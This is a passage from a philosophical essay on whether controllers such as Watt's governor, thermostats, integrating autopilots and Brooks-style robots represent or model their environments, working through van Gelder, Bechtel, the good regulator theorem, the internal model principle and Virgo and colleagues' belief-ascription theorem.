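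Natural selection can do something similar. In Israel's account of the frog, a certain pattern on the eye means that there is a fly in a particular direction. The relevant environments are those in which flying insects typically cause the pattern and are what the frog needs to eat. A biologist has good reason to exclude a laboratory where somebody flicks pellets past the frog, because such laboratories played no part in shaping the response. The frog's needs also help determine which information matters. The pattern carries information about both the fly's distance and its direction, but on Israel's account only the direction controls the strike.

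Even so, frogs' ancestors must sometimes have snapped at drifting seeds. Those occasions belong to the history that shaped the response, and if we include them, the pattern doesn't strictly carry the information that a fly is present. We could exclude them as abnormal, but we can't determine from the history alone what makes them abnormal. We could also say that the pattern's function is to indicate flies and that it sometimes fails, but that abandons strict information for an account like Dretske's later one. Similarly, the trolley's designer can now ignore the cleaner but still has to decide whether to allow for a broken wire.

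## The Watt governor and the case against representation

The designer of the book circuit can write a meaning beside each of its separate states. The centrifugal governor, which James Watt adapted from windmills in the 1780s to steady his steam engines, has no such states, and its parts move smoothly and all at once. In "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder used it to argue that a machine can respond well to its surroundings without representing them. He offered the governor as a model of how minds might work if they aren't computers, though he didn't claim that it thinks.

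### Two balls on a spindle

A mill's steam engine slows down when somebody connects another loom, and speeds up when somebody disconnects one. A worker could correct for this by adjusting the steam valve by hand, but might react too slowly. With Watt's governor, the engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle that carries two hinged arms with a metal ball at the end of each. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

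Let θ be the angle between an arm and the vertical, l the length of the arm, g the acceleration due to gravity and ω the speed of the engine. The spindle turns n times as fast as the engine, so its speed is nω. Van Gelder's equation for the arm is

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′,

where θ′ is the rate at which the angle changes and θ″ is the rate at which θ′ changes. The rotation pushes the arm outwards (first term), its weight pulls it back (second term), and friction, whose strength is r, slows it until it settles (third term).

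Once the arm has settled, θ′ and θ″ are both zero and the first two terms balance, so

cos θ = g / (l(nω)²).

With an arm half a metre long, the angle is about 38 degrees when the spindle turns at 5 radians per second and about 57 degrees at 6. Below about 4.4 radians per second, or 42 turns a minute, the formula would require a cosine greater than 1. The arm then hangs straight down, and its angle is the same whether the spindle is turning slowly or not at all.

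The formula also ignores the weight of the arm. An exercise in CodeCogs' *Centifugal and Inertia Engine Governors* corrects for this by multiplying the cosine by (M + m/2)/(M + m/3), where M is the mass of the ball and m the mass of a uniform arm. At 5 radians per second, an arm half as heavy as the ball settles at about 33 degrees instead of 38. An angle therefore indicates a speed only if the arm's length and mass are fixed, much as a pressure gauge reads correctly only if its spring is sound.

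### Van Gelder's case

Van Gelder compares Watt's device with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how much to change the pressure and how far to move the valve, move the valve, and start again. Such a device would contain a symbol for the engine's speed and pass it from one part to another. Watt's governor has no separate stages of measuring, calculating and adjusting.

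Van Gelder denies that the angle of the governor's arm represents the engine's speed. He argues that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, and that even if the angle correlates with the speed, correlation isn't enough for representation. Few philosophers would dispute the point about correlation, since tree rings correlate with a tree's age without representing it.

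He then argues that the correlation itself fails whenever the speed is changing. Suppose several looms stop at once and the spindle quickly speeds up from 5 to 6 radians per second. The arm takes time to rise, so for a moment it is still near 38 degrees. It then rises to 57, passing through 50, the angle at which it would settle if the spindle were turning at 5.5. The linkage moves the valve throughout, so the valve responds to an angle that doesn't match the speed.

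Van Gelder's deepest objection is that the arm and the engine continuously determine each other. The engine's speed affects the arm's angle, the angle affects the flow of steam, and the steam affects the speed, all at the same time, so there is no moment when one merely indicates the state of the other. He thinks representation, in which one thing stands for another, is too simple a concept for this relationship, and that we need the mathematics of coupled systems to describe it.

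The failure of correlation is less damaging than it looks. We can rearrange the equation for the arm to give

(nω)² = (θ″ + rθ′ + (g/l) sin θ) / (sin θ cos θ).

As long as the arm is neither vertical nor horizontal, anyone who filmed it could work out the spindle's exact speed at every moment, even while it was changing. The arm's motion therefore carries information that its angle alone does not. But the linkage transmits only the angle, so nothing in the engine uses this extra information. If something must be used to count as a representation, then the arm's motion does not represent the spindle's exact speed.

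### A stand-in for speed

In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, the philosopher William Bechtel (1998) accepts van Gelder's view that a representation stands in for something else and so lets a system behave appropriately towards it. He argues that the governor's arms meet this condition. The speed of a flywheel can't open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to put the speed into a form that the valve mechanism could use. On this account, the angle of the arms carries information about the flywheel's speed for the valve.

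Bechtel doesn't think it matters that engineers never use the word "representation". He thinks the governor is so simple that most people see how the arm registers speed without being told, and that this is the first thing one would point out to someone who didn't. The delay doesn't worry him either, because a chain of causes takes time and a representation that lags behind its object may partly misrepresent it. He relies on Millikan's view that function matters more than correlation. On this view, an alarm designed to detect radiation leaks represents a leak when it sounds, even if there has never been one.

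Bechtel sees no reason why a stand-in can't also affect the thing it stands for, and this seems right. A speedometer shows a car's speed even if the driver slows down after looking at it and so changes what it shows. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a post on a psychology blog, describes how a long-standing admirer of van Gelder's argument came to doubt part of it after reading Bechtel.

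Van Gelder would probably answer that this makes representation too common. A drive belt moves with the flywheel, the loom depends on that motion, and the millwright installed the belt for this purpose. Yet nobody says that the belt represents the flywheel's speed to the loom. Bechtel could reply that the loom needs the belt for power, whereas the valve needs the arm because the arm's angle varies with speed. Steam powers the engine, and the arm only regulates the steam. This difference is real, but by the same standard every float in a cistern would also count as a representation.

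Van Gelder could also argue that calling the arm a representation adds nothing, because the equations already predict everything the governor does. However, an electric governor with a magnetic speed sensor would do the same job and obey different equations. If both devices are described as having a part that indicates speed, an engineer knows what to check when either fails. But as with McCarthy's thermostats of different designs, it may be enough to describe what the parts are for, without calling any of them a representation.

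### What the governor holds steady

Descriptions of the governor, including van Gelder's, usually say that it keeps an engine at a constant speed. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, argues that this is a mistake, and that it hides what the device does. He adds an equation for the engine,

Iω′ = P₁ − P,

where I is the rotational inertia, P₁ the turning force from the steam and P the opposing force from the workload. The speed is steady only when P₁ equals P. A heavier load therefore needs more steam, which needs a lower arm, which needs a lower speed. If the engine really kept to one speed, the arm would stay at one angle and the valve could never let in more steam for an extra loom.

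Speed depends fairly weakly on load. In the textbook solution that Weinberger uses, the settled speed varies inversely with the square root of the load, so if the load falls by about 31 per cent, a spindle that was turning at 5 radians per second settles at 6. Engineers could not hold a quantity exactly constant under changing loads until the 1920s, when they developed the type of control now used for cruise control in cars.

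Weinberger concludes that the governor's important achievement is to match the supply of steam to the demand, which it does through the feedback loop between speed and steam. He compares this to a bath with the tap running and the plug out. If the tap runs faster, the water rises until the extra pressure drives it out as fast as it comes in. In the long run, the tap alone determines the outflow, although at any moment the outflow depends on the depth of the water and the size of the drain.

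Weinberger's analysis also weakens van Gelder's argument from mutual influence. In Weinberger's causal diagram, the speed affects the angle, the angle affects P₁, and P₁ affects how the speed changes next. Each link runs in one direction, though together they form a loop. Weinberger adds that the model changes little if we ignore the arm's delay and treat its angle as depending only on the present speed. If the flywheel is heavy enough that its speed barely changes while the arm settles, the angle and speed have nearly the correlation that van Gelder denied.

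But Weinberger's account makes it less clear what the arm would represent. Once the engine has settled, each angle corresponds to one load as well as one speed, as in other controllers whose state settles at the value of a disturbance. Just after some looms stop, however, the load has already fallen while the speed and the angle have barely changed. This suggests that the arm indicates speed, and load only through speed. Millikan's approach may give a different answer, because on that approach what the arm represents depends on what must be true for its consumer, the valve, to do its job. A high arm would mean "light load" if the valve's job is to supply the steam that the load requires, but "too fast" if its job is to keep the speed within limits, as Watt's customers wanted. Bechtel chooses speed because he starts from why Watt put the arm there.

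Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, thinks that philosophers have given too much weight to intuitions about the governor. He suggests comparing cognition instead with analog computers such as the MONIAC, a 1949 machine in which water flowing between tanks models the flow of money through a national economy. The water moves continuously and the levels in the tanks affect one another, features that van Gelder considered hard to reconcile with representation. Yet the water represents money for the economists who built and read the machine. The comparison therefore shows that continuous mutual influence is compatible with representation, but it doesn't show that the governor's arm represents anything for the engine.

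### With the belt off

Some philosophers have proposed a stricter test, under which a representation must be usable when the thing it represents is absent. John Haugeland (1991) gave the example of plants that turn their leaves to follow the sun. The sun guides the leaves, so nothing in the plant needs to stand in for it. A plant that kept turning correctly under thick cloud would be a better candidate for representing the sun.

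Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio (1994) describe certain problems as "representation-hungry". Some of these involve things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, such as planning next week's journey. Others require a system to respond in the same way to things that have little in common physically, such as everything in a house that is worth stealing. In both cases, the surroundings provide no simple signal that can guide behaviour directly, in the way that sunlight guides leaves that turn to follow the sun.

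Clark and Rick Grush (1999) apply the idea to fast movements. When a person reaches quickly for a cup, signals from the moving arm may return to the brain too late to correct the movement. Clark and Grush suggest that a circuit in the brain predicts those signals, so that the brain can use the predictions to guide the arm. The same circuit might also run when someone only imagines reaching. They regard inner states that can make such predictions without a current signal from the arm as a clear case of representation.

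To test the governor, we can take the belt off the spindle while the engine is running. The arms fall, the valve opens wide and the engine races. The arms' delay keeps a brief trace of the earlier speed, but this only makes the valve respond late. Nothing else in the governor preserves the engine's last speed or estimates its present one, so the governor fails the absence test. On Bechtel's account, however, the fallen arms clearly misrepresent the engine's speed, since they indicate a slow engine when the engine is dangerously fast.

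The book circuit passes the test, at least while the bell is working. Between rings it receives no signal from the book, but its state can still send a robot to the right room. Passing requires very little complexity, since one exclusive-or gate and a delay are enough.

However, the absence test excludes a signal that many biologists and philosophers treat as a standard example of representation, the one in a frog's visual system when it sees a fly. That signal normally stops when the fly has gone, and the frog doesn't need to keep track of absent flies to catch one in plain view. Bechtel suggests that higher-level representations, such as those used in planning, are built on low-level ones like this and may inherit their content from them. They could hardly do so if the low-level states had no content. The absence test explains why a system would need an internal stand-in better than it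 shows that every other useful signal represents nothing.

### Robots that look again

In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made the case against representation in engineering. Many earlier robots built a model of their surroundings from sensor readings, used it to make a plan, and then carried out the plan. Brooks thought most of this was unnecessary and often a hindrance. His slogan was that the world is its own best model. A robot can use its sensors to check whether a chair is in front of it, and the result will be more up to date than any stored description.

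*Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991) explains that Brooks's robots could wander, avoid obstacles and follow corridors. Their controllers were made of small finite automata running in parallel, each reading only perhaps 10 or 20 bits of the sensory input. Each skill had its own automata, and the builders added new skills on top of those that already worked. The wiring determined which signals overrode others. For example, when an object loomed ahead, the output of a module for stopping short could override a command to move.

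Kirsh imagines a robot of this kind collecting drink cans. The module that moves the hand might take over as soon as the camera image stopped moving and contained a streak of red. Those two cues would be enough, so no central program would have to signal that the robot had arrived. Nothing in the robot would compare goals or predict the results of its actions, though an observer might think it was choosing between goals. Kirsh summarises the approach as exchanging representation for control.

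He also notes that the robots are "riddled with wires" whose signals covary with earlier signals, and often with things outside the robot, such as real edges. If covariation were enough for representation, Brooks's robots would be full of representations. Kirsh takes Brooks to be rejecting a more specific kind of representation, symbols that a system can combine and manipulate like words in a sentence. On that reading, Brooks could accept everything Bechtel says about the governor's arm and still deny that his robots need the kind of representations AI researchers were building.

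Kirsh mainly disagrees with Brooks about how far the method can go. He presents Brooks's challenge as the claim that 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts. He agrees that much activity needs none, and extends the idea to some tasks that look intellectual. Somebody doing a jigsaw, for example, can often find the next piece by looking at the shapes and colours, if these narrow the choice enough. But people also take advice, remember similar cases, leave themselves reminders and imagine what would happen if they did something else. Kirsh thinks these activities require concepts, which let people recognise a property that different things share and consider whether something else might have it too.

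A can-collecting robot can find a red can by looking. But suppose a caretaker tells it, "The cans on the third floor are full, so leave them," while it is on the first floor, where it cannot see or touch anything that indicates which cans to leave. To follow the instruction later, the robot needs a lasting state that concerns the third floor. If it is to cope with similar instructions about other floors and objects, it helps if that state has parts that can recombine. Kirsh argues that concepts are either necessary for certain kinds of perception, learning and control or make them computationally simpler. He also rejects the idea that using concepts must be slow, since a speaker chooses among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds.

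Work in Brooks's own laboratory supports part of this reply. Around 1990, Maja Matarić built Toto, a robot that used sonar and a compass to recognise walls and corridors, stored them as a network of landmarks and could return to one when told to. Toto had no central map that a separate planner consulted, because each landmark was itself a small active part of the controller. But the network guided the robot towards places that its sensors couldn't yet detect, so it passes the absence test. (Researchers have more recently offered a theorem against Brooks's view, about agents that can reach many different goals.)

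By 2002, many cognitive scientists considered the dispute over representation settled. *Representation in dynamical and embodied cognition* (Keijzer, 2002) reports two standard replies to critics like van Gelder and Brooks. One is that they attack only complete models of the world, though there are many other kinds of representation. The other is that their examples come from movement and other low-level processes, whereas thought, language and memory require representations. Keijzer thinks the dispute is far from settled, because these replies stretch the word "representation" until it no longer explains what cognitive scientists introduced it to explain.

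In his view, they needed representations to explain how an animal or machine can pursue a goal when its senses don't give it enough information. An internal model can explain this, but a state that merely covaries with something outside can't, because it depends on the signal that is missing. Keijzer's example is a robot made by Christopher Longuet-Higgins, which moves around a table and rings a bell when it reaches the edge, although it has no sensor for edges. A piece of sandpaper under its baseplate has the same shape as the table. As the robot moves, its main wheels drive two small wheels that shift the paper, so their position on the paper always corresponds to the robot's position on the table. When a small wheel meets a ridge at the edge of the paper, it closes a circuit that rings the bell.

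By this standard, the governor's arm is not a representation, and Keijzer would use a different word for similar states in animals and robots. The disagreement with Bechtel is partly verbal, since Bechtel never claimed that the arm was an internal model. Still, Keijzer's distinction tracks a difference in what the machines can do. If we remove the signal from the flywheel, the governor's arm falls. The sandpaper robot can keep track of an edge it has never detected, and if we put it on a larger table without changing the paper, it will ring for help well before it reaches the edge.

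## The regulator that is said to need a model

Longuet-Higgins's robot contains a model of the table because its builder cut the sandpaper to the right shape. Some theorists have claimed that anything that regulates a system well must contain a model of that system, even if nobody put one there. If they are right, the Watt governor contains a model, and so does every thermostat that keeps a room comfortable.

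The best-known version of the claim comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that a regulator must make a model, and they concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment. Researchers still use the result in this way. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI and takes it to mean that a good regulator must contain a good approximation of the system it regulates, but Conant and Ashby proved a much weaker claim.

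### One action for each state

Their proof concerns three variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome. A fixed function ψ gives the outcome for each combination of action and state, so Z = ψ(R, S). Each state has a fixed probability, and the regulator's behaviour is given by p(R|S), the probability that it takes each action in each state.

Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure the variation by its entropy,

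H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

The entropy H(Z) is zero if one outcome is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as any regulator could.

Suppose cold, mild and hot days are equally likely, and a device in a living room can do one of three things.

| Action | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | fine | warm | warm |
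| Do nothing | cool | fine | warm |
| Draw the blinds | cool | fine | fine |

The device draws the blinds on hot days, does nothing on mild days, and on cold days chooses at random between heating and doing nothing. The room is then fine with probability 5/6 and cool with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the device always heats on cold days, the room is always fine and the entropy falls to zero. (The probabilities follow a more abstract example in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*.)

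The general argument works in the same way. Suppose that in some state of the system, a regulator sometimes produces outcome a and sometimes outcome b, and that a is at least as likely as b overall. If the regulator always produced a in that state, the probabilities of a and b would become more unequal, which would lower the entropy. The original regulator therefore wasn't optimal. So in any state of the system, all the actions an optimal regulator might take must lead to the same outcome.

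The regulator may still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome, such as doing nothing and drawing the blinds on a mild day. Conant and Ashby regard this randomness as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator takes exactly one action in each state of the system, so a function h: S → R gives its action. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulators have such a function, which is all they mean by calling a regulator a "model". They acknowledge that other regulators can be just as successful without being models in this sense.

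### A model of almost nothing

The function h may give the same action in every state. If drawing the blinds kept the room comfortable in all weather, a device that always drew them would be a "model" of the weather, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. Alicea and colleagues rely on a one-to-one mapping between regulator and system, but the theorem doesn't provide one. The function h also doesn't relate changes in the regulator to changes in the system, whereas a structural model, in our sense, has to match both states and changes.

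Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of S. A device that only passes on whatever state it receives would therefore count as a model of a very complicated system. The theorem's measure of success, low entropy, is also odd. *A Straightforward Explanation* repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that almost always brings a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit (about 177 Celsius). The thermostat does well by this measure because the temperature hardly varies, even though the room is as hot as an oven.

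Wentworth first relaxes the assumption of perfect knowledge. If the regulator receives data X from which it could work out S, but not S itself, the proof still holds and the regulator's action must still be a function of S. If X leaves S uncertain, Wentworth replaces the goal of low entropy with high expected utility, meaning the average value of the outcome. The simplest optimal regulator's action then depends only on the posterior, the probability of each system state given the data.

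This makes the regulator *equivalent* to one that computes the posterior and then acts on it. But a regulator can produce the same outputs without computing any probabilities, just as someone can catch a bus every morning by leaving when the radio news starts, without knowing the timetable.

Wentworth therefore adds a memory, M. The regulator receives X, stores some of it in M, and later receives a second piece of data, Y, before it acts. Y determines which problem the regulator has to solve. Suppose a hotel's night porter reads a barometer and leaves a note for the morning manager, who never sees the barometer. The four possible readings correspond to chances of rain of 10, 10, 40 and 80 per cent.

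If the manager only has to decide whether to put cushions on the terrace, and does so unless rain is more likely than not, two possible notes are enough, one for the first three readings and one for the fourth. If a wedding party also arrives on some mornings, and the manager should then hire a marquee when the chance of rain is above 25 per cent, the porter needs three possible notes, one for each probability. The two readings that give 10 per cent can still share a note, because no decision depends on the difference between them.

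Wentworth proves that the memory must correspond one to one with the posterior under four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- It has to keep information from an earlier stage until a later one.
- It keeps as little information as it can while remaining optimal.
- For any two different posteriors, Y can pose at least one problem to which the best answers differ.

The argument resembles the Myhill-Nerode theorem, with the later problems in place of the continuations. The result is a much better reason to speak of a model, since the note has to preserve every difference in the chance of rain that might matter. It gives us a "world model" in the sense of an encoding of the present state, or at least of the evidence about it, but not in the sense of a predictor.

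However, few simple regulators meet the conditions. A bimetal thermostat, for example, has only one problem to solve, and the current temperature is available whenever it must act.

### Two autopilots in a crosswind

Conant and Ashby were mainly interested in regulators that detect a disturbance before it does harm. If cold air blows on a cow, its skin detects the cold and its body makes more heat before its blood has cooled. They thought that regulators that respond only to errors were inferior, because they can't act until an error has occurred. However, control theorists have a theorem about models in regulators that respond to errors.

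Suppose a steady crosswind turns a boat 2 degrees off course, and an autopilot applies a correction u. If we ignore the time the boat takes to turn, its heading error is

y = u + 2,

and the target is 0. A proportional controller with a gain of 4 applies a correction of four times the error in the opposite direction, so u = −4y. Then y = −4y + 2, which gives an error of 0.4 and a correction of −1.6. A gain of 99 would reduce the error to 0.02, but no gain can remove it, just as Watt's governor can't hold an engine at exactly one speed when the load changes.

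An integrating controller uses the error to *change* the correction. With the same gain,

du/dt = −4y.

If the correction u starts at 0, the error is 2e^(−4t), which falls from 2 degrees to about 0.04 after one second. The correction stops changing only when the error is gone. It settles at −2, which is the disturbance with its sign reversed, although the autopilot has no instrument for measuring wind.

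The integrator is the familiar example of the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) states it informally as the claim that a good controller incorporates a model of the dynamics behind the signals it has to track. In our case, the disturbance stays constant, and so does an integrator whose input is zero. The "model" is this shared dynamics, and the number −2 is only the model's current state.

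The required pattern depends on the disturbance. If the wind pushes the boat a further degree off course every second, the correction has to keep growing, but our integrator's output grows only while there is an error, so the boat settles into a constant error of a quarter of a degree. A second integrator, which stores the rate at which the correction should grow, would remove that error. For a disturbance that swings back and forth in a regular wave, the controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency.

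An autopilot that has no sensor and always applies −2 would work perfectly until the wind changed. Wonham claims that a controller must have both feedback and an internal model to keep regulating perfectly when the details of the system vary.

Wonham's 2018 proof uses only sets and functions. It treats the controller, the thing it controls and the source of the outside signals as one system. Wonham assumes that this system, whatever state it starts in, eventually enters a set of states in which the error is zero and remains zero. He also assumes that while the error is zero, the controller receives nothing to respond to, so its present state alone determines its next one.

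Suppose the controller is in the same state in two settled situations. It will then go through the same sequence of states in both. But Wonham's last assumption, detectability, is that any two different settled situations eventually produce different controller states. So the two situations must be the same. Each settled situation therefore has its own controller state, and the controller's states change in step with the outside signals.

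The conclusion is stronger than Conant and Ashby's because it establishes a one-to-one match that covers changes as well as states. But it depends heavily on the detectability condition. *The Internal Model Principle*, an informal guide to the theorem, points out that we can always satisfy this condition by treating two situations as one if the controller never responds to them differently. The model then covers only the differences the controller already responded to.

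### Does the integrator represent the wind?

Once the boat has settled, the integrator's state of −2 carries the information that the wind's effect is 2, provided that the wind is steady and the steering is sound in every possible world. If a fault halves the effect of every correction, the integrator will settle at −4 in the same wind, so its state is more closely tied to the correction needed than to the wind.

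Unlike the governor, the integrator can also maintain its correction when its sensor sticks at "no error". The correction stays at −2, and the boat stays on course as long as the wind stays the same. The proportional controller's correction would drop to 0. The integrator therefore passes the absence test, and we can easily describe it as mistaken if the wind dies while the sensor is stuck.

Richard Kennaway argued in a long online debate about control theory that a controller can work without a model of what it controls, knowledge of the disturbances, or predictions. For example, a room thermostat doesn't detect the sun coming through the window, and a car's cruise control doesn't measure the slope of the road. The designer needs a model to choose the right rule, but Kennaway thinks it is a mistake to attribute that model to the finished device, and he doesn't consider a thermostat to be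 a model of a room.

Kennaway defines a model as signals inside a device that relate to one another as the corresponding properties of the world do. He accepts that engineers sometimes build controllers with such signals, but denies that a thermostat has any, or that a standard industrial controller does, which combines proportional, integral and rate-of-change terms.

One commenter replied that a controller has a model of its surroundings whenever there is mutual information between them, meaning that knowing the controller's state would let us describe the surroundings more briefly. By this standard the thermostat has a model. Kennaway answered that this changes the meaning of the word. He was willing to call the bend of a bimetallic strip a trivial, one-variable model of the temperature, but a thermometer has the same model and doesn't control anything. The thermostat succeeds because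 of its rule for turning the heating on and off, and he could find nothing in the world that the rule was a model of. He seems right, and his point is also a fair criticism of Conant and Ashby's function h.

Another reply is harder to answer. For certain problems, engineers can prove that no controller can do better than a simple linear one, even a controller that contains an explicit model, calculates probabilities and chooses the best action. If that second controller took over halfway through, it could work out everything it needed from the linear controller's state and the current signals. The linear controller's state therefore already contains whatever the explicit model would have used. The commenter concluded that the linear controller has an implicit model.

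But the same commenter pointed out that one linear controller can be optimal for several different problems. We can identify its implicit model of the disturbances only after assuming what it should track and how heavily to weigh its errors. Different assumptions give the same device a different model, so the implicit model depends partly on how we describe the task, roughly as Kennaway suspected.

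The internal model principle applies only to controllers that remove the error completely, which excludes a proportional controller and a thermostat that lets the temperature drift up and down. The integrator has one internal signal, which copies the fact that the wind is constant. This is close to Kennaway's trivial models. But the controller for a regular wave needs two signals, related to each other as the wave's height is to its rate of change. That is a model by Kennaway's definition, even if the engineer was only trying to get rid of an error.

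### Beliefs for every good regulator

Virgo and colleagues drop the requirement of perfect tracking and the assumption of detectability, but they also change what having a model means. On their account, a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently ascribe beliefs to it.

Their agent is a Moore machine, like the lamp controller, with states X, a readout r and an update rule u. The environment has its own set of states Y and a function e. Given the environment's present state and the agent's action, e gives the environment's next state and a sensor reading. If the agent is in state x and the environment is in state y, then one step works as follows:

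(y′, s) = e(y, r(x)), and the agent moves to u(x, s).

The observer chooses a good set G, which contains every combination (x, y) that counts as success. A regulating set R is a non-empty set of combinations inside G that the system never leaves once it has entered. The agent is a good regulator if at least one such set exists, so it doesn't have to succeed from every starting point.

A heater has two states, on and off. In each step, the temperature rises by 1 if the heater is on and falls by 1 if it is off. The heater then reads the new temperature and is on for the next step if the reading is 2 or less, and off otherwise. The good temperatures are 2 and 3.

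| Heater now | Temperature now | Next temperature | Heater next |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 2 | 3 | off |
| off | 3 | 2 | on |
| on | 3 | 4 | off |
| off | 2 | 1 | on |

The states in the first two rows alternate forever, and those in the last two leave the good range immediately. So R contains only (on, 2) and (off, 3).

The belief map ψ gives, for each state of the agent, the environment states that occur with it in R:

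ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

Here ψ(on) = {2} and ψ(off) = {3}. When the heater is on, the observer interprets it as believing that the temperature is 2, and when it is off, as believing that the temperature is 3.

Not every assignment of beliefs will do. Virgo and colleagues require the beliefs to change as a sensible person's would. Suppose somebody knows that the environment is in one of the states in a set B, takes action a and then gets the reading s. That person can conclude that the environment is now in

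update(B, a, s) = {y′ : for some y in B, e(y, a) = (y′, s)}.

The person may also forget some of this and settle for a larger set. So ψ is consistent if, for every state x and every reading s,

update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

When the heater is on, the observer ascribes to it the belief that the temperature is 2. Heating should raise the temperature to 3. If the reading is 3, the heater turns off, and the belief ascribed to it in the "off" state is {3}, as the condition requires. The original belief rules out any other reading, so for those readings the updated set is empty and the condition holds automatically.

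To prove that this always works, take any state x and any y in ψ(x). By the definition of ψ, the combination (x, y) is in R. Let y′ be the next environment state and s the reading. Since the system never leaves R, the combination (u(x, s), y′) is also in R, so y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)). This holds for every y in ψ(x), so everything in the updated set belongs to the new belief, as the condition requires. Each step also works in reverse, so if ψ is consistent, the system can never leave R.

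Virgo and colleagues represent the goal by letting φ(x) be the set of environment states that are good when the agent is in state x. R lies inside G exactly when ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every x. Under this condition, the agent always "believes" that its goal is satisfied, and acts so that, according to its beliefs, the goal will still be satisfied at the next step. They prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it in this way.

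Rosenschein's proof about the book circuit has much the same form, but he started with the intended meanings and derived the update rule from them. Virgo and colleagues start with a finished machine and find meanings that its update rule keeps true. Their larger sets, which allow for forgetting, correspond to his weaker values such as "?".

### The timer, the doorstop and the detective

The heater's controller could be replaced with a timer that has no sensor and alternates between on and off. If the timer starts on at a temperature of 2, it goes through the same steps as the controller. R is the same, so the belief map is the same, and the timer also "believes" that the temperature is 2 when it is on.

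The two devices behave differently after a disturbance. Suppose somebody opens a door while the heater is off, and the temperature falls from 3 to 1 instead of 2. The original controller keeps the heater on for two steps. The temperature reaches 2 after the first, and the usual pattern resumes. With the timer, the temperature alternates between 1 and 2 from then on, and the timer's ascribed beliefs are wrong at every step, with nothing to correct them. Even with the good range widened to 1 through 4, the largest regulating set ascribes the same beliefs to both devices, {1, 2, 3} when the heater is on and {2, 3, 4} when it is off.

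The theorem can't distinguish them because it considers only what happens inside R, where the sensor never adds any information. The same problem arose with the range of possible worlds. In worlds without open doors, the timer's state carries information about the temperature just as well as the thermostat's does.

Virgo and colleagues discuss an even simpler device, a doorstop. It has one state, one action and one possible sensor reading, but it keeps the door where people want it. By the theorem, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs. Its only belief set is R itself, and the updating amounts to "the world is somewhere in R, and R is a set it never leaves, so it is still in R". Because the doorstop has only one state, the belief never varies. The model is trivial, and Virgo and colleagues don't think an observer needs to take it seriously.

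Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. These agents seem to be counterexamples to the claim that every good regulator has a model, but the theorem applies to them too. The models it provides for them may be trivial or nearly so.

The other extreme is a detective who looks for clues, questions witnesses and eliminates suspects until one is left. The beliefs an observer would ascribe to the detective depend heavily on what the detective has found out. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the difference is how far an agent and its environment are "intertwined", and leave that idea for further work.

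The timer's model isn't trivial in the doorstop's sense, because its ascribed beliefs vary with its state. But they vary in a fixed order whatever happens in the room, so checking for triviality isn't enough. The book circuit is more like the detective. If the good set contains every combination in which the circuit's state matches the book's room, the circuit's next belief depends on whether the bell rings, so no timer could replace it unless the bell rang on a schedule.

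### Being a model and having one

The same four researchers had already connected beliefs of this kind with the internal model principle. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as a map from the states of one system onto the states of a simpler one that preserves how they change. For example, British traffic lights go through red, red with amber, green, and amber. If each phase lasts one step, a device that flips between two states at every step is a model of the lights. One of its states corresponds to red or green, and the other to the two phases with amber.

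We can also read each state of this device as a belief. The first state stands for the belief that the lights are either red or green. One step later they must be in one of the amber phases, and the second state stands for that belief. Baltieri and colleagues prove that, for systems without inputs, whenever one system is a model of another in the sense of the internal model principle, an observer can interpret the model as tracking the other system by a form of Bayesian filtering. In Bayesian filtering, beliefs about a hidden state change as time passes and observations arrive. Their version tracks only which states are possible, without assigning them probabilities.

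Baltieri and colleagues add that the filtering is very simple. The beliefs change over time, but the system's observations never affect the next belief. This is true of the flipping device, the timer, and the integrating autopilot once the boat is on course, when the error signal is zero and there is nothing left to observe. The principle therefore leaves out most of what makes the detective's beliefs interesting, and Baltieri and colleagues regard the Bayesian notion of a model as more general.

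The principle has one advantage over the later theorem. Baltieri and colleagues follow control theorists in requiring that the whole system eventually reach the target states and stay there, wherever it starts. The thermostat meets a requirement of this kind, because it returns to its usual pattern from any temperature, but the timer doesn't. Anyone who wants to credit only the thermostat with tracking the temperature could add this requirement to the theorem of Virgo and colleagues. The doorstop would probably still meet it in a house where doors only drift towards the doorstop.

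This earlier paper also uses "trivial" slightly differently. Suppose a world consists of traffic lights and a tide that rises and falls independently of them. A device that copies the lights is a model of that whole world, since one can map the world onto it by ignoring the tide. But the model is trivial, because the device's state gives no information about the tide.

### What the observer has to choose

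Virgo and colleagues list three choices that an observer must make before the theorem applies: what to treat as the agent and where it ends, what it is trying to do, and how it is supposed to be doing it. The last is the choice of R. With a good range of 1 to 4, an observer of our thermostat may pick the largest regulating set, which gives the vague beliefs above, or the smaller set of (on, 2) and (off, 3), which gives exact ones. Both interpretations of the same device are consistent.

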